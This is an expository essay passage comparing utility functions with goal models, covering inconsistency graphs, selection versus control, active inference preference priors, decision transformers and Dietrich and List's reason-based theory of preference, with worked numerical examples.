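Ngo finds these graphs promising but is suspicious of any "global" measure of inconsistency. He is looking for approaches that work the same way at every scale and resolve most conflicts locally. He doesn't explain the suspicion further, but one good reason for it is that a global measure is hard to compute. Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, note that computing a graph's inconsistency is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every graph. Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023), in *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, found a polynomial-time algorithm, but only for graphs of bounded treewidth, which are roughly those not too far from being trees. A graph of a person's beliefs and goals may not meet that condition.

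Another reason is that people can work only on conflicts they have noticed, and they are unwilling to revise some beliefs. Samiei and colleagues, who include Richardson, build both limits into their algorithm. At each step, it picks some arrows to attend to and some probabilities it may change, then reduces the inconsistency among those arrows. Ngo acknowledges in his post that Richardson's practical method is local.

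Samiei and colleagues tested the algorithm on four small graphs of four to seven variables. Attending to every arrow at once removed 99.2% of the inconsistency on average. Attending only to the arrows touching one randomly chosen variable removed 99.4%, while attending to a random half of the arrows removed 72.2%. In these graphs, local attention worked about as well as global attention when the arrows shared a variable. But the researchers needed the global measure to find this out, and they could compute it easily because the graphs were so small. In a large graph, fixing one conflict can create others among arrows the agent isn't attending to, and an agent with no global measure might never notice. Even when it attends to only some of the arrows, the algorithm also minimises the same kind of total as before, which differs from the bargaining in Ngo's parliament.

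The same paper puts an agent's beliefs, utilities and actions into one graph. If the architect's cathedral is over budget, she can change her actions by redesigning it, her preferences by learning to be content with a smaller one, or her beliefs by persuading herself that more money will turn up. If she is completely confident in her beliefs and can change only her actions, the least inconsistent action is the one that maximises expected utility. The result is elegant but offers limited support for goal models, because the modeller has to put the utility function into the graph.

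### The cathedral and the painting

*On Goal-Models* describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal models as "local but deep". A utility function is global because it gives a number to any state or history of the world. Ngo's central examples are functions of the goods people consume, from economics, and functions of people's welfare, from moral philosophy. He considers these shallow because they depend on fairly simple features that one can evaluate in almost any world. Someone with a goal model, such as a person who wants to build a great cathedral or paint a beautiful picture, has an idea of the finished work, including how its parts should fit together. She may be unable to say how far a given cathedral is from her ideal, or whether she would prefer some chance of one cathedral to some chance of another. Ngo suspects that these are the wrong questions, since great artists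 are often great because they won't compromise. They keep moving in whichever direction seems to bring them closer to a single goal.

A utility function can represent preferences about how parts fit together. Suppose an architect prefers a Gothic tower on a Gothic nave and a Romanesque tower on a Romanesque nave. A utility function can represent these preferences by giving each of the four combinations its own number. Scoring towers and naves separately and adding the scores won't work, because the first preference requires the Gothic tower to score higher than the Romanesque one and the second requires it to score lower. Someone who refuses to compromise can also have a preference ordering. If she gives beauty absolute priority over cost, she can still rank every pair of designs, although she may have no utility function, for the reason Debreu identified.

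The remaining claim is that she cannot compare designs that are far from her ideal. She can order designs close to her current draft. For example, she can say whether a wider door would make it better. If the design involves 30 either-or decisions, there are about a billion possible cathedrals, but only 30 of them differ from her draft in a single decision. She can improve the draft by comparing it with those 30, without scoring cathedrals in styles she would not consider. So Ngo's example shows that a wider ordering would take a lot of computation and that she can do much of her work without it, but not that her goal fails to imply one.

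Ngo's remarks fit either possibility. He says scoring cathedrals might be very hard, which would be true if the answers existed but took a lot of working out. He also says it feels like the wrong question, which suggests there may be no answers. One way to find out would be to give the architect more time. Suppose she cannot rank a design with a dome against one with a spire. If she eventually reaches the same verdict regardless of which design she studies first, her goal probably implied that verdict. If she ends up preferring whichever she studied first, her goal had left the question open and the process of thinking settled it. The claim that no wider ordering exists must mean that none follows from her goal, since an observer can always construct some complete ordering that fits what she does, as *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* showed.

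If the architect improves her draft one decision at a time, she may reach a spire design that no single change would improve, even though a domed design would suit her better. To discover this, she has to compare whole designs, including some very different from her current draft.

### Selection and control

The AI researcher Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes two things that people call optimisation. A selection process tries out options, gets a score for each, and outputs the best it has found. Trying a bad option does no harm, because only the final output counts. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it flies only one path, and each adjustment affects what it can do next.

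The distinction between selection and control is relevant to whether an agent needs a utility function. A selection process has explicit options and an explicit scoring function, but a controller doesn't need to contain a scoring function. For example, a simple thermostat can switch on the heating when the room is cold without ranking all possible temperatures. Anyone who wants to measure how well a controller optimises has to supply or infer a utility function and imagine the paths the controller didn't take. Demski says there may be no correct function to infer.

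Selection and control can also be nested. A chess program is a controller during a game, since it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Demski considers several ways to make the distinction precise and finds problems with each. One is that only the final result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. Evolution by natural selection is a problem for this version, because it seems to be a clear case of selection even though it happens live, in the real world. He ends up unsure whether he has distinguished two kinds of system or two ways of analysing a system.

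Ngo uses the distinction to explain how an agent could pursue a goal without scoring every outcome. A rocket with a fixed target keeps checking and correcting its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. He wonders whether intelligent agents steer similarly through much more complicated spaces, at least when they are close to their goals. For example, a chief executive may mostly be trying to keep a company on a stable upward path. A high school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, so she first has to select a plan by judging which is most likely to work. A dancer steers while performing, but she earlier had to choose a piece to learn, a style to focus on and a career.

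A commenter objected that the student's choice is still control in Demski's sense, because she will have only one career. On this reading, the distinction between selection and control depends on how much the chooser has to rely on a model of the world to predict how an option will turn out. A dancer who learns six dances, performs them all for her coach and asks which was best is closer to selection, because she only has to predict whether the competition judges will share her coach's taste. If she chooses a dance before learning any of them, she also has to predict how well she will perform it.

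The objection seems right about Demski's terms, but it weakens Ngo's point only a little. A controller can contain a search, as the chess program shows. The student can live only one life, but she can imagine several and compare them. To do that, she needs a standard that covers quite different careers, and a picture of one ideal career may not provide it.

### Selecting plans to fit an identity

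This gap in the account may be why Ngo asks where the standards for selection come from. He suggests that selecting a goal is itself part of a larger control process, in which people maintain their identities. Someone who thinks of herself as a good person or as successful keeps adjusting her life to fit that idea. She picks goals and plans that are consistent with it and avoids evidence against it. The student might choose business school over music because it fits her idea of herself as ambitious, without working out how good each resulting life would be. Ngo adds that when many people share an identity, they can act together as a "distributed agent".

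A commenter asked where identities come from and what makes one preferable to another. Ngo answered that people prefer identities that fit better with the ones they already have, and that this preference ultimately comes from whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded in the past. But someone with a strong enough identity can withstand a lot of negative reward, as when people endure torture without giving up who they are.

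A defender of utility functions might say that this theory still depends on a numerical quantity, since rewards can be larger or smaller. The torture example is a fair reply to the simplest version of this objection, on which people now maximise the reward that once shaped them. But past rewards could have produced a stable utility function as easily as an identity, and the example doesn't show which. The prisoner who stays silent might be acting on her idea of herself, or she might just rank betraying her friends below pain. "Fits better with" is also a comparison, so if the student can say which of two careers fits her identity better, she has an ordering of careers. That ordering comes from her identity, though, and she need not have worked it out for careers she has never considered.

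Another commenter pictured goals as layers in a model of the world. He wants to see his family, so he chooses to go to Chicago, so he chooses to book a flight, and so on down to particular movements. Difficulties at a lower level can make him reconsider a higher one. If every flight is full, he might invite his family to visit him instead. A ranking of destinations with Chicago at the top would not show that he was going there to see his family.

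### Managed and unmanaged goals

A follow-up post on 18 February 2026 used goal models to rethink the distinction philosophers usually draw between terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. The post suggests that much of this distinction is about whether one process manages another. Suppose an agent wants caffeine, decides on coffee and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent decides to have tea instead. If the subprocess were a free agent with coffee as its goal, it would keep pushing for a trip to the coffee shop and might sabotage the tea-making. A managed subprocess works within limits, and the process that started it can change it or shut it down.

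The post treats management as a matter of degree and argues that restrictions meant to block a few bad actions can also block many useful lines of thought. It recommends trust instead, which means choosing subprocesses that already value honesty and cooperation and leaving them free to work.

While the agent still wants coffee, a managed subprocess and an unmanaged one could rank every way of getting it identically. They behave differently only when the agent changes its mind. As with Erna and the last apple, a defender of orderings can redescribe the outcomes, here as "coffee while the agent still wants it". But somebody must then anticipate every reason for calling off the search, whereas a manager can call it off for an unforeseen reason.

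It is much less clear whether people have such subprocesses. Some commenters on the follow-up post argued that a person has roughly one planning system, which works on different goals in turn, so goals compete for its attention but don't make plans against each other. Another commenter disagreed and described lying awake with several conflicting drives, one toward sleep because tomorrow has to go well and another away from it because sleep brings tomorrow closer. Both sides relied largely on introspection, though one commenter also cited indirect evidence from neuroscience. One would expect a person to want incompatible things at bedtime if several agents were bargaining, but also if a single planner were receiving conflicting signals about what to do next.

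## Goals as probability distributions: planning as inference

Ngo took from predictive processing the idea that beliefs and goals are both generative models. Active inference, a neuroscience theory of perception and action, makes this idea precise by writing a goal as a probability distribution. Control as inference, a related approach to reinforcement learning, does the same. In both, an agent plans by working back from the outcome it wants to the actions likely to produce it, much as it would explain a wet street by working back to the likely cause.

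### Preference priors

Bayesian inference computes how probable each explanation is from a model and some data, and it doesn't include goals. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, therefore add a separate distribution over observations that represents what an agent wants rather than what it expects. Other researchers call this a preference prior. For example, a hungry rat's preference prior might assign a probability of 0.99 to being fed, while its world-model assigns 0.3.

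The agent uses its world-model to predict the distribution of outcomes under each plan, and favours plans whose predictions match the prior. In the version used in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025), a better match makes a plan more probable. The agent then adds the probabilities of all plans that recommend the same next action, and takes the action with the highest total.

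A designer can turn any reward function R into a preference prior p:

p(x) = exp(R(x)) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. A prior with no zeros can also be converted back to R(x), which is the logarithm of p(x) plus a constant. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference prior is effectively designing a reward function, and that active inference and reinforcement learning have more in common than people often claim. So depending on how the agent uses it, the prior could be a utility function in different notation, much as Zynda's 1-to-10 scale was probability in different notation.

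### Two restaurants

Suppose a diner's preference prior assigns probability 0.8 to soup and 0.2 to salad. Restaurant A always serves soup. Restaurant B serves soup with probability 0.8 and salad otherwise, and the diner can't choose which.

Millidge and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to pursue goals expressed as a prior p(x) over outcomes. If q(x) is the predicted probability of outcome x under a plan, the agent can maximise the expected log prior, Σ q(x) ln p(x). Or it can minimise the divergence of its predictions from the prior, measured by relative entropy, which Richardson and Halpern also use to score conflicting beliefs.

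The expected log prior is an expected utility, with ln p(x) as the utility of x. Soup has a utility of ln 0.8, or −0.223, and salad has a utility of ln 0.2, or −1.609. Restaurant B therefore has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−0.223) + 0.2 × (−1.609) = −0.500. Its divergence is zero because the probabilities of its predicted outcomes match the prior.

| | Expected log prior (higher is better) | Entropy | Divergence (lower is better) |
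|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant A | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Restaurant B | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The diner chooses A if she maximises expected utility and B if she minimises divergence. The choices differ because minimising divergence is the same as maximising the expected log prior plus the entropy of the prediction, −Σ q(x) ln q(x), which measures how uncertain the outcome is. A's entropy is zero because its menu is certain, while B's is 0.500, which is enough to give B the higher total.

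The divergence ranking violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Certain soup ranks above certain salad because its divergence is lower (0.223 against 1.609). Now mix each with soup, so that the diner gets soup with probability 0.8 and the original option otherwise. The first mixture is still certain soup, which is restaurant A, and the second is restaurant B. Under the axiom, A should rank above B, but B ranks higher by divergence. No utilities for soup and salad can reproduce this ranking, because any that put soup above salad also put A above B.

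The diner still has a preference ordering, because divergence gives every plan a number and so ranks all plans completely and transitively. Awkwardly, though, she would choose in advance to give up the right to swap dishes. If B's kitchen announced salad, she would swap it for soup if she could, since she ranks certain soup above certain salad. But if she could always swap, she would in effect be at restaurant A, which she ranks below B.

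A fixed menu with soup on four days and salad on the fifth would not suit her, even though it offers variety. If she scores each day separately, as active inference agents usually do, the menu's average divergence is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500, which is worse than the 0.223 for soup every day. The entropy term improves her score only when she doesn't know which dish is coming. A decision theorist could redescribe the outcomes, as with Erna's apple, and treat "soup that might have been salad" as a different dish from soup.

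The prior also depends on the scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility leaves expected-utility rankings unchanged, but it changes the diner's prior from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.94 and 0.06. The divergences are then 0.061 for A and 0.115 for B, so A has both the lower divergence and the higher expected utility. Millidge and colleagues note that the two objectives become identical in the limit of a very sharply peaked prior.

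### Evidence from human choices

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues tested whether people behave like the diner. They asked 20 people not to eat for at least three and a half hours, then offered them pairs of lotteries over snacks. Each lottery contained one or more different snacks, all equally likely. When the two theories made different predictions, 75% of choices agreed with divergence minimisation, which favours the lottery with more possible snacks. In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of colours, knowing only that one colour from their chosen set would appear on a screen. They tended to choose the larger set.

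The snack results are hard to interpret because the researchers could only make the expected utilities of the two lotteries similar, not equal. A utility theorist could also say that people enjoy a little suspense. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* describes the theory as an extension of utility maximisation, because its objective is expected utility plus an entropy bonus. The formula does have that form, but the entropy bonus is also the reason independence fails.

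Millidge and colleagues see further support in probability matching. If one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time. They then win on 82% of trials (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while always choosing the better option would win on 90%. Minimising a divergence can produce this behaviour, but if the outcomes are winning and losing, it does so only when the preference prior assigns winning a probability of exactly 0.82. An agent whose prior assigns it 0.9 or more would always choose the better option. The explanation therefore needs independent evidence about the prior. Millidge and colleagues also suggest that the extra exploration may help in changing environments, where an agent that always chooses the option that looks best could miss improvements in the others.

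### What control as inference maximises

Control as inference stays close to expected utility. Millidge and colleagues derive its usual objective from the expected log prior, plus a bonus for keeping actions random. Such an agent would go to A about 57% of the time and to B about 43%. It still scores A higher, and its randomness helps it explore, but it does not seek out informative observations. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) reports that extending the method to partially observable environments does not change this.

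Inference can also make an agent too optimistic. Suppose someone assumes she will be rich next year and infers what she must have done. She might infer that she bought a winning lottery ticket, but she can choose only to buy a ticket, not to win. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, show that planning differs from the standard kinds of inference in how it weights entropy terms. With the right weights, the agent chooses its actions without changing the probabilities its world-model gives to events. They found that the standard kinds are adequate for planning only in environments with little randomness.

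Their method scores a plan by (1/λ) ln E[exp(λR)], where R is the reward, E is the expected value and λ controls the attitude to risk. For example, a certain reward of 3 always scores 3. An even chance of 0 or 4 scores 3.33 when λ is 1, so it ranks higher, but 2.20 when λ is 0.1, so it ranks lower. As λ approaches zero, its score approaches its expected reward of 2. For any fixed positive λ, the method ranks plans by expected utility, with exp(λR) as the utility, so this form of planning as inference does use a utility function.

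### What active inference minimises

Active inference agents minimise a quantity known as expected free energy. Torresan and colleagues write it, for each future step of a plan, as

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk measures how far the predicted states diverge from the preference prior. Ambiguity measures how unclear the observations in those states would be, and novelty measures how much the agent expects to learn about how its environment works. The restaurant example has no ambiguity and nothing to learn, so only risk remains and the agent chooses B. Torresan and colleagues also cite a proof by Da Costa and colleagues that minimising expected free energy can maximise reward, but the restaurant example shows that this does not hold for every preference prior.

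Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, build expected free energy in stages. They start from ordinary inference and add the correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which gives a planner that maximises expected reward. Another entropy term makes the planner minimise risk instead, and further terms favour informative observations. They tested the planners for 1,000 episodes in each of three small worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid with hidden holes and can use a step to scan for them. In RockSample, it can inspect rocks from a distance before deciding whether to sample them. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold while avoiding pits and a monster.

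| What the planner optimises | Frozen Lake (success) | RockSample (average reward) | Wumpus World (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

Replacing expected reward with risk helped only in Wumpus World, where the agent could slip when moving. Most of the remaining improvement came from the information terms. In RockSample, the full planner inspected rocks and retrieved 98.7% of the good ones, while the other planners walked straight to the exit for its fixed reward of 1.

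The planners in the experiment chose actions according to the state of the world, not according to readings they had yet to receive, so the reward-only planner could not represent a plan such as "inspect the rock, and sample it only if the reading is good." The information terms compensated for that limit. An agent that could represent such a plan could evaluate it by expected reward alone, and inspecting would often be worthwhile, so these results do not show that expected utility is a poor guide.

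### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Torresan and colleagues studied how the form of the prior affects an active inference agent. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner in four moves. Only 6 of the 256 possible plans succeed, and the agents did not know at first where each move would take them.

A hard goal puts almost all of the prior's probability on one tile, while a soft goal spreads it according to each tile's distance from the goal. A shaped goal has a different distribution for every step, so it describes a route as well as a destination. The researchers trained ten agents of each type for 200 episodes.

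All the agents with hard, shaped goals succeeded from episode 8 onwards. Those with soft, shaped goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally after episode 17. Without shaping, performance dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most episodes. Overall, these agents reached the goal 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard ones. (These percentages seem to count steps rather than episodes, since an agent can reach the goal only at the last of an episode's five steps.) With ten agents in each group, the difference between soft and hard goals is too small to mean much. However, the agents without shaping learned more about the grid and found all six routes.

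The entropy term helps explain why agents without shaping sometimes favoured plans that fail. Suppose the prior gives 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. An agent knows that one plan reaches the goal on the fourth move. The first three moves each lead to another tile and have a risk of 4.61, and the last has a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. The agent has never tried a second four-move plan and thinks that every tile is equally likely after each move. That plan's risk is only 1.91 a move, or 7.6 in total, so the agent prefers it. If the agent scored plans by expected log prior, without the entropy term, it would prefer the familiar plan, at −13.9 against −16.4.

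This shows a problem with the entropy bonus, which treats the agent's ignorance as a real spread of outcomes. In this example, the familiar plan would win on risk only if the prior gave each of the other tiles less than about one chance in seven million. Torresan and colleagues say that softer goals reduce the problem. They also point out that an agent that tries unfamiliar plans learns where they lead, so its mistake works as a kind of exploration.

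The prior in these experiments is a list of nine numbers, or one list for each step. This fits Ngo's complaint that a distribution over observations hides how a model works. The shaped prior specifies a route to the corner but no reason for going there, so it is no deeper than a reward function over the same nine tiles.

### Decision transformers

A decision transformer pursues a goal without scoring plans. *ACT* (2023) describes the method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. A researcher starts with recordings of agents acting in some environment, such as a video game, and for each moment adds up the rewards still to come. A neural network of the kind used in language models then learns to predict the next action from this total, the current state and the earlier steps. At each step of a new game, the researcher gives the network a high target total, as if the recording were going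 to end well, and the agent takes the predicted action.

If "success" means reaching the target, the agent draws an action a in state s from this distribution:

P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The network learns the left-hand side directly, so it uses no utility function when it acts. A reply to *On Goal-Models* adds that it may not even be possible to get an estimate from such a system of how likely it is to reach its goal. Someone still had to score the recordings, but a label such as "won" would be enough.

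The formula also has a weakness, since an action's probability depends on how often the recorded agents took it and not just on how well it works. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a related problem with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

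Suppose the recorded players choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because they must choose two more, and those who start with a heart win half the time. One third of the winners therefore started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. The agent copies these proportions and wins two thirds of its games, although it could win them all. When it starts with a diamond, it plays perfectly from then on, because every winner who started that way chose three diamonds. It starts with a heart too often because it copies first choices from players who continued at random, even though it would continue perfectly after a diamond.

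Douglas and colleagues prove that an agent can overcome this problem by repeatedly retraining on its own games. In the card game, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, approaching certainty. The agent's goal is always to win, but how likely it is to choose one card over the other depends on whose games it learned from. Its choice probabilities therefore don't give a ranking that follows from its goal alone.

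Decision transformers can also learn the wrong cause of success. Douglas and colleagues describe an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. If the recordings leave out what the expert knew, both buying and selling appear always to make a profit. A model trained on them picks one at random, predicts a profit and loses money half the time. Its prediction fails because a purchase was evidence that the price would rise only when the expert made it. Retraining the model on its own trades would correct its predictions but wouldn't give it the expert's knowledge.

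Luck causes another kind of failure. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average reward is −2.5. The recorded agents chose both actions equally often. A third of the recordings that end with a reward of 1 therefore contain the gamble, so an agent with a target of 1 gambles a third of the time. Its average reward is −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 ≈ −0.17. More recordings would not help, since the proportions would stay the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that the method finds the best policy only under strong conditions, including an environment with almost no randomness.

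Paster and colleagues fix the problem by grouping recordings in a way that doesn't depend on luck. The agent then aims for a high average reward across a group instead of a high reward in a single recording. It earned the full reward of 1 in the gambling game, and its best score in Connect Four against a partly random opponent rose from 0.80 to 0.99 out of 1. The modified agent still doesn't use a utility function when it acts, but its training now averages over chance, as an expected-utility maximiser would when choosing.

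## Preferences built from properties: Dietrich and List's four cakes

A preference prior over the tiles of a grid gives each tile a probability but doesn't explain why one tile is better than another. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2013) derive the ranking of alternatives from their features. They criticize standard rational choice theory for treating preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed, with no account of how those preferences form or change.

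Their model has four parts. The alternatives are the things the agent ranks, such as cakes, cars or policies. A property is anything that an alternative either has or lacks, such as being vegetarian. The agent's motivational state, M, is the set of properties that currently affect its preferences, which Dietrich and List call the salient ones. After suffering from gallstones, for instance, someone may start to choose food by whether it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Finally, a weighing relation ranks combinations of properties. To compare two alternatives, the agent lists the salient properties of each and prefers the alternative with the higher-ranked list:

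x ≽ y in state M exactly when {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

The weighing relation, written ≥, stays the same when M changes.

### One weighing relation, four orderings

Suppose a diner is choosing among four cakes, and the only properties that can matter to her are sweetness (S) and healthiness (H). Her weighing relation is

{S, H} > {H} > {S} > ∅

where ∅ is the empty list. She has four possible motivational states, and each gives her a different ordering. ("Plain" here means not sweet.)

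| What matters to her | Her ordering |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet healthy ≻ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | sweet healthy ~ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain healthy ~ plain unhealthy |
| Health only | sweet healthy ~ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ~ plain unhealthy |
| Neither | all four tie |

When only sweetness matters, both sweet cakes have the list {S} and both plain cakes have the empty list, so the sweet cakes tie with each other and rank above the plain ones. Four cakes form six pairs, so the four orderings contain 24 comparisons, all of which follow from a chain with three links.

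Suppose a friend has seen the diner choose only when she was thinking about health. He knows her complete ordering in that state, with the healthy cakes on top and sweetness making no difference. But another diner, who dislikes sweet things and might have the weighing relation {H} > {S, H} > ∅ > {S}, would have the same ordering in that state. If only sweetness mattered, the first diner would rank the sweet cakes at the top and the second would rank them at the bottom. The friend cannot predict which ranking his companion would have.

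He would learn more from the ordering she has when both properties matter, because it compares all four lists. If he also knew which cakes were sweet, which were healthy and that she cared about both, he could work out her weighing relation and derive the other three orderings. But the ordering doesn't contain those facts. Someone who knows only that she ranks the cakes 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst cannot tell which would tie if she stopped caring about health. The difference in the house buyers' reasons showed only when a new house appeared, but her ordering already covers every cake and still doesn't show how she would rank them in another state.

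Changing the motivational state can also reverse a player's choice in a game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Dietrich and List use a weighing relation that adds up the salient payoffs. If only her own payoff is salient, a player prefers to defect whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). If both players' payoffs are salient, she prefers to cooperate in either case (4 against 3, or 3 against 2).

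### What the theorems prove

Two axioms describe how an agent's orderings in different states fit together:

- If two alternatives have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If more properties become salient, but neither of two alternatives has any of the new ones, the agent's preference between those two stays the same.

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, discuss an apparent counterexample to the axiom about new properties. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant, and neither serves wine. When he starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, he gets into a more sophisticated frame of mind and switches to the vegan restaurant. Dietrich and List answer that sophisticated food must also have become salient to him, and that one of the restaurants offers it. This may be right, but a theorist who can always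 add another property after the fact can protect the axiom from any evidence.

Their main theorem concerns agents whose ordering is complete and transitive in every motivational state. Such an agent satisfies both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates all its orderings. The theorem requires that if two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing just the properties they share.

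An example shows why. A diner can attend to sweetness and icing together, or to sweetness and nuts together, but never to sweetness alone. She chooses among a sweet iced cake, a sweet nutty cake and a plain cake that has none of these properties. When she attends to sweetness and icing, the nutty cake's list is just {sweet}, and she prefers it to the plain cake. When she attends to sweetness and nuts, the iced cake's list is just {sweet}, and she prefers the plain cake to it. No weighing relation can rank {sweet} both above and below the empty list, yet she violates neither axiom. The axioms would rule out this pattern if she could attend to sweetness alone, because in that state she would have to prefer the nutty cake to the plain one and the plain one to the iced one, while being indifferent between the nutty and iced cakes.

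Two weighing relations generate the same orderings if and only if they agree on every pair of lists that can occur together in some state. In the original example, all four lists occur when both properties are salient, so only one relation generates the diner's orderings. If she could never think about sweetness and health at once, she would never have to compare {S} with {H}, and a relation could rank them either way and still generate her orderings.

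A stronger version of the second axiom also covers new properties that both alternatives have. Someone who likes custard on sweet pies but not on savoury ones can violate it. When she thinks only about custard, she prefers a pie without it. When she also considers that both pies are sweet, she prefers the one with custard. If an agent satisfies the stronger axiom, and every subset of a possible state is also possible, a separable weighing relation can represent the agent's preferences. In a separable relation, adding the same property to two lists never changes which one ranks higher.

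The simplest separable relations give each property a weight and add the weights. Weights of 2 for health and 1 for sweetness reproduce all four cake orderings. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), Dietrich and List prove that, under similar axioms, preferences have an additive form if they are continuous and the alternatives vary continuously along several dimensions, at least three of which can matter on their own. Adding weights would save a bounded agent a lot of work, because with twenty yes-or-no properties, a general weighing relation may have to rank about a million combinations, while an additive one needs only 20 weights. But adding fails when the value of one property depends on another, as with the architect's towers and naves.

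None of these theorems shows that the diner has a weighing relation in her head. The proof of the main theorem constructs the relation from her preference orderings, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed utilities from preferences over lotteries. Dietrich and List allow a thin reading, on which the relation is only a set of dispositions to prefer some alternatives to others and could be little more than a summary of her preferences. They also allow a richer reading, on which it consists of judgements that some combinations of properties are better than others, and these judgements are a source of her preferences.

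### Gaps and cycles

The theorems assume complete orderings, but the model can also represent incomplete ones. Suppose the diner cannot rank {H} against {S}, but her other comparisons are unchanged. When both properties matter, she cannot rank the plain healthy cake against the sweet unhealthy one, though she still puts the sweet healthy cake first and the plain unhealthy cake last. When only one property matters, her ordering is complete because she never has to compare {H} with {S}.

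Thinking harder about the cakes would not fill this gap, because her weighing relation contains no answer to find. The house buyer with no exchange rate between quiet and a garden has the same kind of gap. If the buyer stopped caring about gardens, the gap would disappear, even though she would have learned nothing new about the houses and would still have no exchange rate.

A weighing relation can contain a cycle even when every ordering it generates is transitive. Dietrich and List imagine a market with three cars: a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. A buyer comparing single properties ranks speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. When speed and size are salient, the Hummer's list is {fast, big}, the Beetle's is {fast} and the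 hybrid's is {big}, so she ranks the cars in that order. The cycle never appears in her ranking of the cars because no state requires her to rank all three single properties at once.

It would show if the market also had a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only environmentally friendly. With all three properties salient, she would have to rank those cars against each other, and her ordering could not be transitive. Dietrich and List prove that a complete and transitive weighing relation is available if every combination of properties that can occur belongs to some alternative with exactly those properties. (They also assume that any two motivational states fit inside some larger one.)

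The circle could cost the buyer money if she attended only to the properties on which two cars differ. The Beetle and the hybrid differ in speed and size, so she would prefer the Beetle. The hybrid and the Hummer differ in speed and environmental friendliness, so she would prefer the hybrid. The Hummer and the Beetle differ in size and environmental friendliness, so she would prefer the Hummer. A dealer could then profit by trading her round the circle, as with the stamp collector.

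### Keeping one fixed ordering

Dietrich and List doubt that a defender of orderings can always explain a change of preference as a response to new information, even by describing the alternatives more finely. The explanation may work for the gallstone patient, who has learned what rich food does to him and whose preferences over fully described outcomes may not have changed. But a man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would find the wine tempting and want to drink. He need not expect to learn anything about wine there. Also, information usually accumulates, but people can switch back and forth between caring about health and caring about taste as their surroundings change.

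Dietrich and List find a different defence more promising, which separates the cakes as a modeller describes them from the cakes as the diner perceives them. When only sweetness matters, she perceives just two kinds of cake. Her preferences over perceived cakes never change, and the weighing relation is her ordering of them. They think that psychology may have to settle which description is more accurate. On either description, the diner's four orderings come from another ranking. The model also specifies which properties the cakes have and which of those properties she is attending to.

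### The last apple

The example of Erna, the dinner guest who declines the last apple but takes one when other fruit remains, comes from the economist Amartya Sen. No fixed ordering of "apple" and "nothing" fits both her choices. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

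Erna's choices fit a single weighing relation. Let F be "gets some fruit" and L be "takes the last piece", and suppose she ranks {F} > ∅ > {F, L}. The last apple has the list {F, L}, so she takes nothing. When the basket holds two apples, each has the list {F}, so she takes one. The same properties matter to her both times, but whether an apple has L depends on what else is on offer. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, distinguish such cases from ones where the setting changes which properties matter, as the bar does for the drinker.

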